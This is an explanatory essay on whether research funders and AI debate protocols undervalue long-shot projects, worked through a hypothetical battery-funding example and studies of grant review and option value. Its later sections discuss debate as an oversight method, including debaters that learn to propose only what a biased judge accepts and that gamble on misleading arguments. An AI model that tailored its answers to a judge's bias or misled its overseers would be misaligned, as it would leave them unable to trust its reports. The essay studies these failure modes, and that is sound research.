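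The result of the revised analysis also depends heavily on statistical adjustments. With adjustments for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as the number of references, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel. Without adjustments, the gap was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could have been zero. The researchers think the adjustments reveal a penalty that other differences between proposals had hidden. That is plausible, and the working paper found a smaller penalty in the full set of scores even without adjustments. But the revised estimate uses only 689 scores, from at most 72 proposals. All the scores for one proposal share the same novelty, so they provide much less evidence about novelty than scores from 689 different proposals would.

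The same experiment gives stronger evidence about expertise, because the researchers assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more problems. If so, the reviewers in Lane and colleagues' experiments were partly right to treat a low score as a sign that whoever gave it knew more than they did. Experts didn't penalize novelty more than other reviewers did, which counts against the idea that they were protecting their field from competitors.

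However, novel proposals can be easy to check. Testing a new combination of ideas might take a month, while a conventional study of aging could take 20 years. These results are evidence of a bias toward checkable projects only to the extent that novel projects also take longer or cost more to test.

### Should funders reward disagreement?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, ranks proposals mainly by their average review score. Critics say this favors safe projects that every reviewer likes moderately over bold ones that some love and others hate. In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked whether scientists would choose proposals differently.

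Carson and colleagues recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants and gave each four sets of four projects to rank. Each project had the title and abstract of a real grant, plus 30 invented review scores and a summary of their average and spread. The team measured spread by the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and varied it separately from the average to see how much each mattered.

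The average mattered far more than the variance. Raising the average by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, while raising the variance by one standard deviation increased it by 1.8 points. But the scientists liked some disagreement. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance. For example, they would favor a project with an average of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5 over one with an average of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3. NIH's method would rank the second project higher.

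In Carson and colleagues' experiment, replacing a middling 5 with the worst possible score hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible score helped. This seems to conflict with Lane and colleagues' results, but the tasks were different. Lane and colleagues' reviewers had to reconsider an opinion they had already given, and they saw only a range of other people's scores. The scientists in Carson and colleagues' study saw all 30 scores at once and had no earlier opinion to defend. This suggests that a funder could reduce the effect of negative scores by collecting reviews independently and showing the decision-maker the full set.

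Scientists who worked close to a project's topic liked disagreement among reviewers more, at least if they said they always opened the abstracts. So experts may score proposals harshly yet be more willing to back one that divides other experts. Budgets also mattered in a second experiment, where 250 scientists picked four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a project with more disagreement than the ones they kept. When they could add a project instead, they showed no clear preference for disagreement.

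These choices were hypothetical, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists Carson and colleagues contacted completed the study. People who volunteer for a survey about research funding may be unusually interested in changing it. Even if the survey measured preferences accurately, applying them would change only about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% if funders used the preferences of scientists closest to the topic.

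Rewarding disagreement may also do little for long shots. Every reviewer could agree that Alice's battery has a 1 in 32 chance of working and give it the same mediocre score, so the variance of its scores would be zero despite the risk. Boudreau and colleagues found that novel proposals in their experiment received lower scores, but reviewers disagreed about them no more than about conventional ones. A bonus for disagreement wouldn't have helped those novel proposals, because it helps only when some reviewers already favor the idea.

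### Is the penalty a mistake?

Reviewers may mark novel proposals down because novel research is worth less on average, a possibility Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out. They cite Lee Fleming's study of patents, which found that new combinations of technologies were less successful on average but produced more of the breakthroughs. Whether that justifies a penalty depends on how much weight breakthroughs get in the average. If they count at their full value and novel work is still worth less on average, a funder should prefer conventional work. If the average mostly reflects how often projects succeed, Alice's battery would also look bad, even though its expected value is higher than that of Bob's project.

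There is good evidence that review scores contain useful information. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The relationship held after they adjusted for the applicants' track records, so reviewers weren't simply rewarding reputation.

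This makes it harder to dismiss reviewers' doubts about novel work, but it doesn't show that reviewers lower their scores by the right amount. If they took half a point off every highly novel proposal for no good reason, their scores could still predict citations well across the whole set. Li and Agha could only follow grants that NIH funded, so their results can't show what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Citations, like the measure Jiang used to score AI-generated ideas, also favor work that other researchers are ready to build on.

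Reviewers may also be less accurate about novel work. In a separate study of NIH committees, which Boudreau and colleagues describe, Danielle Li found that committees favored applicants who cited their members' research. But the committees' decisions on those applicants' proposals matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely, probably because the members knew the subject. Nobody knows a truly new subject that well, so scores for the most novel proposals may be less reliable than the NIH averages suggest, though not necessarily too low.

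A better test would compare novel and conventional projects that received the same score. If reviewers undervalue novelty, the novel projects should turn out to be worth more on average, because they had to be better to earn that score.

The test is hard to carry out with long shots. A funder that backs 32 projects like Alice's has a 36% chance of seeing none succeed, even if her odds are exactly right. A long shot returns 1.7 units more on average than Bob's project, but each one returns either 400 or nothing. The funder would therefore need about 6,700 such grants before that difference stood out clearly from chance (a gap of two standard errors). Rejected ideas don't help, because many never get another trial. Boudreau and colleagues cite work in which between a third and a half of rejected applicants gave up that line of research.

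A funder could learn more quickly by checking the steps instead of the final outcomes. Alice gives her material a 50% chance of conducting. If skeptical reviewers put such chances at 40%, about 100 grants would be enough to tell which figure is closer, because the funder can usually learn whether some of the conditions held even when a project fails. The funder would have to ask applicants and reviewers for these probabilities in advance and fund some proposals that the reviewers marked down. It would still have to wait for the rare successes to learn whether 400 was a fair estimate of their value.

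## Can anyone argue for discoveries that nobody can yet describe?

A funder who checks a project's steps along the way can also stop paying when the early results are bad. The calculation that gave Alice's battery a net value of 4.5 left out this option because it assumed the funder would commit all 8 units at the start. It also included only the payoff Alice could name, though research sometimes leads to discoveries nobody was looking for. Alice can estimate the value of being able to stop early, but the value of unexpected discoveries is much harder to argue about.

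### The right to stop

Suppose Alice splits her project in two. A pilot costing 1 unit tests whether the material can be made and whether it conducts. If both conditions hold, which happens 1 time in 4, the funder pays the other 7 units. Otherwise the project ends.

After a successful pilot only three conditions remain, so the battery's chance of working rises to 1 in 8. The rest of the project then has an expected value of 50 and costs 7. Seen from the start, the whole plan is worth

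¼ × (50 − 7) − 1 = 9.75.

Option value is the value added by being able to decide later, with more information. Here it is 9.75 − 4.5, or 5.25. The gain comes entirely from the three cases in four where the pilot fails and the funder keeps 7 units, since the battery is no more likely to work than before.

| | All 8 units at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's net value | 4.5 | 9.75 |
| Her net value if the chance of conducting is 0.4, not 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
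| Payoff at which she matches Bob's net value of 2.8 | 346 | 178 |
| Probability of each condition at which she matches Bob | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The pilot also makes Alice's case less dependent on the estimated chance of conducting. When she asked for all 8 units, Bob could reverse the ranking by arguing that the chance was 0.4. With a pilot first, her proposal stays well ahead even at 0.4, so the judge can choose without deciding whether Bob's estimate is right.

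Bob can split his project too, but he gains little because the project fails only 1 time in 10. Even a perfect first test that used 1 of his 8 units would save him 0.7 units on average, raising his net value to 3.5.

Alice's pilot is itself checkable, because if it succeeds she can bring the judge measurements to inspect, as Bob did with his lab records. But a sample that conducts is worth nothing to a customer, so Bob can truthfully say that the pilot won't produce anything useful. Alice has to persuade the judge that the pilot is valuable because of the decision it informs.

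### Funding research in stages

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when to start a project that the funder can abandon at any point. In their example from oil exploration, drilling a field may lose money on average, but a cheap seismic test can show whether the field is worth drilling. Paying for the test can therefore make sense even when drilling without it wouldn't.

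In their main model, the funder pays the costs gradually and receives the benefit only after the last stage. Each stage also improves the estimate of that benefit. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ (mu) the current estimate of the benefit, and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of that estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, the funder should continue as long as

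E[Y | Y ≥ μ] ≥ C,

where Y is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. In words, the funder takes the average of all values of Y that are at least μ, and continues if that average is at least C. For a project with 8 units still to pay, the rule gives these cutoffs:

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
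|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | about 0 |
| 16 | −8.3 |

A funder who faces no uncertainty should start a project only if its benefit covers its cost. When there is a great deal of uncertainty, the funder should start even if finishing the project would do harm on average, because they will finish only if later evidence is much more favorable.

These cutoffs don't apply directly to Alice's battery, because Roberts and Weitzman leave sudden breakthroughs out of their model. The battery is worth either 400 or nothing, and its prospects change in jumps. But the reason behind their result still applies, which is that a funder who can stop funding a project loses only the money spent so far if it's bad, and still gets the full benefit if it's good.

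This helps more when the information arrives early. Roberts and Weitzman mention wind-tunnel tests on small models, which remove much of the uncertainty about a new aircraft for a small part of its cost. When most of the uncertainty lasts until late in a large project, the cutoff rises toward the ordinary one, where expected benefits must cover expected costs. If Alice's funder learned about the same two conditions only after spending 7 of the 8 units, the option to stop would be worth 0.75 instead of 5.25.

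A team that can choose the order of its stages should therefore begin with those that give the most information for their cost, as Roberts and Weitzman point out. For Alice, that is the cheap test most likely to end her project, even if she would rather run another.

### Which project should go first?

The funder may be able to try both projects, one after the other. Suppose the additive and the new chemistry are alternatives for the same product, so the funder would use only the better one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found a rule for choosing which to develop first.

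A searcher faces a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize. Opening a box costs money, and the searcher can stop at any time and keep the best prize so far. Each box has a reservation price, the sure prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The best strategy is to open boxes in order from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and to stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

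If a box costs c to open and holds a prize R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is R − c/p, ignoring delays. For the two battery projects this gives:

| | Bob's project | Alice's, with a payoff of 400 | Alice's, with a payoff of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value minus cost | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Reservation price | 3.1 | 144 | 44 |

Alice's project should go first, even at a payoff of 300, where its net value is only half of Bob's. Weitzman writes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation". The order depends on the chance of a prize large enough to end the search, not on how bad the bad outcomes are, because a searcher who opens an empty box moves on to the next one.

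*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example in terms of information. If the searcher opens the safer box first, they should open the other box next whatever the first one holds, so the first result doesn't help with the next decision. Likewise, the funder should go on to Alice's project even if Bob succeeds, because his success gives the funder only 12, far below 144.

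But starting with Alice gains the funder little, yielding about 7.2 units on average compared with 7.0 for starting with Bob. The gain comes from not having to pay for Bob's trial in the 1 case in 32 where Alice's battery works. The margin is also small in Weitzman's own example, which compares two production technologies. The technology that should be developed first costs more, takes twice as long and would be worth only 19.7 by itself, compared with 55.5 for the other. Developing it first raises the total from 55.9 to 56.3.

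The rule also requires that the funder can afford to keep searching. A funder with a single grant should choose the project with the higher net value, which at a payoff of 300 is Bob's. If every project offered the same prize, the rule would start with the one that had the best chance of success per unit of cost, which would again favor Bob. Weitzman adds that a cheap, low-risk project may deserve to go first if it brings in some income while the search continues. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that the order can also change if the searcher may take a box without opening it, as a manufacturer might by adopting Bob's additive without a trial.

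### Keeping an idea alive

Economists also use option value to argue against irreversible choices. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about developing wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simpler version with two periods.

Suppose a town is thinking of flooding a valley for a dam. Next year the dam will be worth 6. The valley, if left unflooded, is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, depending on whether a rare plant turns out to be useful. A planner who compares averages prefers the dam, at 6 against 5. But a planner who waits to find out about the plant will keep the valley if the plant is useful and build the dam if it isn't, for an average of 8. The option value is the average value of choosing after the facts are known minus the average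 value of the best choice made now, which here is 8 − 6, or 2. The town should wait unless having the dam this year is worth more than 2.

The same formula gives Alice's 5.25. A funder who decides after her pilot makes the best choice each time and averages ¼ × 43, or 10.75. A funder who had to commit the other 7 units in advance would expect 12.5 − 7, or 5.5, which is 5.25 less.

Fisher shows that option value of this kind is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. But it is zero if the decision maker will learn nothing or can't postpone the choice.

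Both advocates can argue that the other's choice may be hard to undo. Alice can say that many rejected applicants give up their line of research, and that a small grant would keep her team together while the funder learns more. Bob can reply that money spent on a battery can't be recovered, so the funder should wait until somebody else has shown that the material conducts.

Bob's advice to wait is sound if another lab is about to run the test, because the funder would save the cost of the pilot. But waiting helps only if information arrives in the meantime. Someone may discover a plant's use while the town waits, but nobody will learn whether Alice's material conducts until somebody makes it. That won't happen if every funder waits for another to pay.

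### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. As Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise*, accepting a theory means treating it as true, which requires good evidence. People can pursue a theory, by developing and testing it, without believing it. Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, gives the example of nineteenth-century chemists who used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research but said they were reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

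Duerr and Fischer say that analogies and rules of thumb are poor reasons to accept a theory but can be legitimate reasons to work on it, since there is often no evidence yet. Alice argues by analogy when she points out that two of four related compounds conduct. Her analogy may be enough to justify a pilot, though it would be a poor reason to build a factory.

But a funder can't choose among many ideas using a lower standard alone. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) describes and criticizes Laudan's suggestion that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is solving problems faster than its rivals. This suits work already under way, but as *What Should We Do in Science?* points out, a new research program can't have had much success before anyone has developed it. If a funder judged by rate of progress alone, Bob's additive would win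 simply because engineers have been testing it for years.

Duerr and Fischer, following the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, prefer to weigh the knowledge a project is expected to produce against its cost. That knowledge can include a negative result. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out, and philosophers call arguments of this kind "no-lose theorems".

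Alice can make a modest version of this argument. The original calculation treated a failed project as worthless. If chemists learned something worth 1 unit from a failed battery, perhaps by ruling out a whole family of compounds, the expected value of her project would rise by almost 1 unit, the same gain as raising its payoff from 400 to 431. An equally useful lesson from a failure of Bob's would add only 0.1, because he rarely fails. The value of a failure therefore matters most for the projects most likely to fail, provided chemists learn something from it. If Alice's material doesn't conduct and nobody can tell why, they may learn very little.

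### Discoveries missing from the list

Alice can at least describe the lesson of a failure in advance, but she can't describe a discovery that nobody has thought of. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that such gaps are normal. As *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) summarizes his argument, when scientists choose the most promising theory they know of, they are also failing to think of others that later scientists will accept.

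In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford argues that modern science is more exposed to this problem than earlier science was. He thinks the growth of science as a profession, peer review and very large projects have made it steadily harder to develop unorthodox theories. *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research* (2019) argues that some conservatism may come from the research process itself. If so, better funding decisions would remove only part of it.

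One prominent kind of scientific realist sees less reason to worry, because they think important parts of the best current theories are at least roughly true and radically different theories are therefore unlikely to be true. Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, describes the temptation to conclude that realists have little reason to encourage a search for such theories. But a realist can agree with Alice that nobody has yet thought of everything a new material might do, since her claim doesn't require giving up modern chemistry.

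Stanford's argument gives a reason to think that important ideas are missing from everyone's list, but no reason to think that they are more likely to turn up in her laboratory than in Bob's.

AI debate has no obvious way to give credit for discoveries that nobody can yet describe. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, for instance, neither debater can reveal a discovery that nobody has conceived of. If Alice could describe one, she would add its value to her project's estimated payoff, and Bob would ask how she arrived at that value. Since she can't, she can only argue that projects like hers lead to surprises more often than projects like his.

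### Every project can promise surprises

Bob will answer that his trial might also lead to a surprise, and he is right that the mere possibility doesn't help the judge choose. If both projects have the same expected value from surprises, that value cancels out when the judge compares them, so Alice needs evidence that the expected values differ.

Alice could start by showing that her field is less explored. The judge could check this by counting new keyword pairs, as Boudreau and colleagues did. But a field may be neglected because everyone who looked at it expected to find nothing. The evidence is stronger if Alice can give another reason for the neglect, for example that the instrument needed to make her material has existed for only a year.

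She could also show that results in her field vary more. Lee Fleming's patent study, which linked new combinations of technologies to breakthroughs, is this kind of evidence. By the logic of Weitzman's rule, only variation that makes very good results more likely should count. A field whose projects range from useless to slightly useful has varied results, but that is no reason to search there first.

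Suppose the judge doubts Alice's payoff and puts it at 300. If the funder has to commit all 8 units at once, her project is worth about 1.4 units less than Bob's. Suppose also that a review of old grants found that 1 project in 100 in little-explored fields led to an unexpected discovery worth 200, compared with 1 in 1,000 in well-explored fields. Surprises would then add an average of 2 units to the value of Alice's project and 0.2 to Bob's, and the difference of 1.8 would put hers ahead. These numbers are hypothetical, but researchers could estimate real ones. The judge would still have to decide whether Alice's project resembles the ones in the review.

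### Will anyone stop the failures?

Bob can also argue against the pilot. It has option value only if the funder stops projects that fail, and funders may find that hard to do. By the time the pilot ends, Alice has a team and a laboratory, and she can probably think of a change to the recipe that might make the material conduct.

At a payoff of 400, Alice's plan is worth 9.75 − 5.25q if the funder still pays the other 7 units in a fraction q of the cases where the pilot fails. That is 7.1 if the funder continues after half of the failed pilots, and 4.5 if the funder always continues. Bob's plan is worth 2.8, so his objection reduces her lead but doesn't eliminate it. At a payoff of 300, her plan is worth 6.6 if the funder always stops after a failed pilot, but it falls below Bob's if the funder continues after more than about 73% of failed pilots.

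Alice can answer by making it harder for the funder to give in. Before the pilot starts, she can name the conductivity she must reach and the deadline. The funder can hold back the 7 units as a separate grant that requires a passing result. The judge could also look up how often this funder has ended projects early. A funder that has never done so shouldn't count the full 5.25.

### Can a judge test a payoff that nobody can name?

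Bob also objects that nobody can test a payoff that nobody can name. Such a payoff has no upper limit either, so an advocate could use it to justify any project at any price. Alice can't fully answer this for a single project. A review of past grants can show whether little-explored fields produce more surprises, but not whether her battery will produce any.

Philosophers have proposed ways to criticize a pursuit without predicting its results. DiMarco and Khalifa (2021), in *Sins of Inquiry*, treat research as a practice of asking and answering questions, with norms for doing both well. On their account, to criticize a project is to claim that it breaks one of these norms. In the battery example, Bob might then be able to object that other chemists have already answered Alice's question, or that her experiment couldn't answer it. He wouldn't have to show that the battery will fail, and Alice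 could respond by changing her plan.

A norm against inquiring into questions that have no true answer would be too strict for long shots, and *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* argues against it. If Alice asks how to build a battery from her material, her question has no true answer in 31 cases out of 32, but nobody can know beforehand whether it has one. The paper proposes instead that inquiry is impermissible if it is rational to be sure that it won't improve understanding. Alice passes this test easily, but so do Bob and nearly everyone else who applies for a grant, which means the test can exclude a hopeless project but can't rank the others.

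Duerr and Fischer ask evaluators to make such choices consistently with their judgments about other cases, usually well-known ones, and don't expect them to reduce the choices to a calculation. A judge who rejects Alice because she can't name every benefit could check which earlier projects the same reasoning would have ruled out. The test is fair only if those projects include the many long shots that came to nothing, because a list of famous successes would make almost any gamble look wise.

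### Long shots with no useful pilot

Alice's pilot was unusual in being cheap, early and always right. Suppose instead that it gives the wrong result one time in five, whether or not the two conditions hold. The funder then sometimes abandons a good material and sometimes pays 7 units for a bad one, and the plan is worth 6.55. The option to stop is still worth about 2 units. If the pilot is wrong about a third of the time, the option is worth nothing, because the funder should continue even after a bad result.

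Some long shots can't be tested well with a small pilot. A small sample may give little evidence about whether a factory could produce the material cheaply, and a test of how a battery ages over many years may itself take many years. If Alice's doubts were mostly about production or aging, she would have to spend most of the money before learning much. The same is true of an instrument that detects nothing until it is built at full size.

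Other projects give no sign of success until they succeed. A mathematician may work on a proof for years without knowing whether the last step is possible. Partial results can be useful in themselves and still provide little evidence of whether the whole proof will work.

Bob can fairly ask any advocate of a long shot whether there is a cheap test that would change the funder's mind. If there is one and the advocate refuses to run it, the judge has good reason to be suspicious. But the lack of such a test isn't evidence that the project will fail. Without one, Alice would have to ask for all 8 units at once, the project's net value would be 4.5 instead of 9.75, and the judge would have nothing to check until most of the money was gone.

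## Would honest debaters still undervalue long shots?

When no easy test exists, the judge can rely only on the debaters' arguments. So far Alice and Bob have each defended a fixed project. Two debaters trained to an honest equilibrium would have more freedom, because Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same thing. Bob could drop the additive and back the battery if that were the better answer. Whether he would depends on what the funder asks and what the judge can check.

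### What an honest equilibrium guarantees

Training is unlikely to reach an honest equilibrium exactly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained by debate is safe. It claims that near the equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.

Buhl and colleagues define a right answer by imagining a process that would take too much computation to run. It would generate every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges would rule on each line. An honest debater gives roughly the answer that people would reach after hearing everything, so it will be wrong wherever people are consistently wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training, but not their systematic ones. A habit of undervaluing distant payoffs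 would be a systematic error.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover in a prover-estimator debate will be right with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error tolerance, if arguments are stable and the prover makes only claims it can answer. With ε at 1%, that probability is at least 95%. If debaters can't find such arguments, the prover's average reward falls below a known threshold, so developers can tell that training hasn't worked. The stronger guarantee from Li and colleagues also covers only claims that the judge can check piece by piece.

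An error rate counts every mistake equally. Buhl and colleagues apply their argument only where a few mistakes can do little harm, but a funder loses far more by rejecting a project that would have succeeded than by funding one that fails.

### "Will it work?"

If the funder asked whether each of 32 projects like Alice's would work, a debater who always said no would be right about 97% of the time, which is better than the 95% in the example above. But if the funder backed only projects that got a yes, it would reject all 32. Each is worth an average of 4.5 units more than it costs, so the funder would forgo an average of 144 units.

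The question would be a good one if debaters could see the future, because they would pick out the one success. Since they can't, the funder should let them answer with a probability and compare that probability with the 2.7% threshold, not with one half.

### "Which project has the higher expected value?"

For a funder who wants the highest total return, this is the right question, and the honest answer is Alice's project, by 1.7 units. Because her payoff is 400, overestimating her probability of success by about 0.4 percentage points would erase that lead (1.7 ÷ 400). Bob's payoff is only 12, so his probability would have to be underestimated by about 14 points (1.7 ÷ 12), which is impossible because it is already 90%. Even if his project were certain to succeed, it would be worth only 12, still less than Alice's 12.5, so the judge has to settle the comparison by examining Alice's figures.

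Past cases could help debaters estimate a success rate. The standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of cases.

| | Checkable project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 12 | 400 |
| Error in the probability that is worth 1.7 units | 14 points | 0.4 points |
| Comparable cases needed for a standard error of that size | about 5 | about 1,700 |

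These numbers are a rough guide. The formula is crude for five cases, and one standard error is a lenient target because chance alone produces a larger error about a third of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

The judge needs only slightly more relative accuracy for Alice's project than for Bob's. An error of 14% of her estimated probability removes the gap, compared with 16% of his. Her estimate requires many more cases because successes like hers are rare. She could reduce the number by estimating each of the five conditions separately, which would take about 270 cases per condition if the conditions are independent. For conductivity, she could count any similar material that has been tested for it, even outside batteries, but she may not find 270 good comparisons for cheap production.

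A debate could handle 1,700 comparable cases if Alice had them, but the main obstacle is that nobody has that many. Irving and colleagues suggest arguing about an average the way one would argue about the count of primes, by halving the set until a single case is left, which takes about 11 steps for 1,700 cases. The debaters would also have to calculate an average for every subset they discussed, and the judge would have to understand how they had divided the cases.

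Asking people for their judgment many times wouldn't replace those cases. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies an existing protocol in which the judge settles a disputed probability by sampling, where each sample may be a human judgment. The number of samples grows with the square of the precision, so estimating a probability to within 0.4 points takes about 1,100 times as many samples as estimating it to within 14 points. Even then, the judge would know precisely what people think about Alice's material, but they might all be wrong.

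### "Which should we fund?"

Which project to fund depends not only on expected value but also on how much the funder can afford to lose, whether it can stop after a pilot, and who would benefit. Two debaters could agree on every number and still honestly recommend different projects. An honest equilibrium requires a true answer, and this question may not have one until the funder says what it wants. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments from their agent's work.

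A funder can avoid much of this difficulty by stating its aim in advance, for example the highest average return over a hundred grants, which makes the question one about expected value. But Buhl and colleagues think research taste and research plans may be especially hard to defend by deductive argument. An honest debater could then correctly sense that Alice's project is promising and still recommend Bob's, because it can't put its reasons into a form the judge would accept.

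### When the debate can't settle the question

Irving and colleagues would let a debater plead ignorance, but the debater has to justify it. In their vacation example, a debater could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. The opponent would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. In the battery debate, a debater could truthfully say that nobody knows Alice's chances to within 0.4 points. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if this kind of argument always wins. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when a debater should have done so and didn't.

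The funder still has to decide when a plea of ignorance succeeds or when an unstable argument leaves prover-estimator debate without an answer. If the funder defaults to keeping the money or funding the more familiar project, Bob gains whenever the debate is inconclusive.

Kenton and colleagues went further in their prompt for math debates. They told the judge that a solution is incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without a complete proof, because a debater might cite results that don't exist. The rule makes sense in mathematics, where a debater can often supply the missing proof. But a research proposal always depends on something that nobody has shown yet, so a judge who applied the same rule would reject every proposal, and would reject the boldest most easily.

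The choice of default can greatly change the payoff Alice needs to win the grant. Suppose the judge has 384 comparable cases with 12 successes, which is 1 in 32, and will depart from the default only if the other project leads by two standard errors. Alice needs a payoff of about 800 if Bob's additive is the default, but only about 220 if her battery is. The projects are equally good at a payoff of 346.

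A funder that makes many grants doesn't need a default of this kind. It can choose whichever project has the higher estimate, even if the gap is small, as long as the estimates aren't biased toward one side. It will often be wrong, but not consistently in the same direction. It does have to correct for luck, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high, especially for long shots, whose estimates are noisier. This correction lowers Alice's estimate by an amount the funder can try to calculate, whereas a default against her applies however large her lead is.

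### Arguments the judge never hears

Judges also run out of time. Kovařík and Carey study debates over pros and cons in which every argument is an independent piece of evidence. The judge's belief is easiest to track as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds give log-odds of 0, and each argument adds or subtracts its strength. An argument for the claim multiplies the odds by about 1.35 if its strength is 0.3, and by about 2.7 if its strength is 1.0.

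If each side can make N arguments, each uses its N strongest. Corollary 12 in the paper shows that both debaters should then open with the same answer, which is the probability that corresponds to

starting log-odds + Alice's N strongest arguments − Bob's N strongest arguments.

The error in log-odds is whatever the judge didn't hear, which is Alice's remaining arguments minus Bob's.

Suppose they are debating whether Alice's material conducts, and the judge starts at even odds. Alice has ten weak points in favor, such as results for distantly related compounds, each worth 0.3 in log odds. Bob has two objections worth 1.0 each, perhaps a discouraging simulation and a failed experiment on a close relative of the material. All the evidence together adds up to 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, a probability of 73%. If each debater presents only two arguments, the total is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4, a probability of 20%.

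| Arguments per side | Alice's total | Bob's total | Judge's final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 31% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% |

After his two objections, Bob fills his turns with irrelevant remarks. If the other four conditions have even chances, the battery is worth 18.3 units at 73% and only 4.9 at 20%, so Alice loses a two-argument debate she should have won easily. Both debaters can foresee this, so they open with 20%, although they know the full evidence supports 73%.

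The effect can also help her. If she has two arguments worth 1.0 each and Bob has ten objections worth 0.3 each, the full evidence gives 27% and the short debate gives 80%. The judge values the battery at 20 units when it is worth 6.7, and wrongly prefers it to the additive. Short debates favor a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weak ones. That would hurt long shots if new ideas usually have scattered hints in their favor and one or two well-known obstacles against them. But a new idea can also have one strong calculation in its favor and dozens of small practical doubts against it, and Kovařík and Carey's result gives no reason to expect either pattern more than the other.

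Swapping the order of the speakers wouldn't reveal this error either. The judge can learn more from the strength of each side's last argument. If Alice began with her best points and her second is worth 0.3, each remaining point is worth at most 0.3. But eight more worth 0.3 each would add 2.4, enough to bring the judge from 20% back to 73%, so the judge has reason to ask how many she has left.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as addition, but may not work in general. In this example, Alice could present her ten points as a total of 3.0, and Bob could dispute any one of them or argue that they aren't independent. If all ten results came from one laboratory with one faulty instrument, they might be worth no more than a single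 point, and the probability would fall to about 15%. The judge can't settle that objection by checking one result.

### Learning what the judge will accept

Since people may use only a trained debater's opening answer, it matters which project the debater has learned to propose.

Suppose the judge is biased and won't back a long shot with a 1 in 32 chance unless its payoff is at least 600. A debater that proposes one with a payoff of 400 will lose however well it argues. After enough losses, both debaters will stop proposing such long shots. They will both open with the additive and have nothing to debate, so the judge will never see a case that might expose the bias. This can happen even if neither debater knows the judge is biased or means to flatter it.

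Win-or-lose rewards strengthen this tendency. A debater that expects to win 90% of the time with the additive and 60% of the time with the battery will choose the additive, however much more the battery is worth. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater that expects to lose has the opposite incentive and will gamble on any argument that might change the result. That argument could be subtle and important, or it could be misleading. They suggest that judges could discourage such gambles by giving graded scores.

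In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn what convinces the judge without ever seeing the correct answers. In one of their examples, the proposer picks an answer and a supporting argument at random and changes them only after a loss. The usual objective gives the opponent no reason to prefer one reply to another, so the opponent may keep giving replies that don't make the proposer lose. One time in four, the proposer starts with a wrong answer and a weak argument, never loses, and so repeats the wrong answer forever. On average, at least a quarter of its answers are wrong, though it loses no more than 1.5 debates. The problem disappears in this example if the opponent is scored only on losses it could have avoided.

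The paper also covers judges who make mistakes. For some tasks, the debaters' errors grow in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts times the number of errors they might have made with a perfect judge, even if the debaters cooperate. In ordinary online learning, where the learner eventually sees the answers, the number of errors stays much closer to the number of wrong labels. The theorem concerns arbitrary mistakes and is not about research funding, but it is a reason not to assume that a slightly biased judge will produce only slightly biased debaters.

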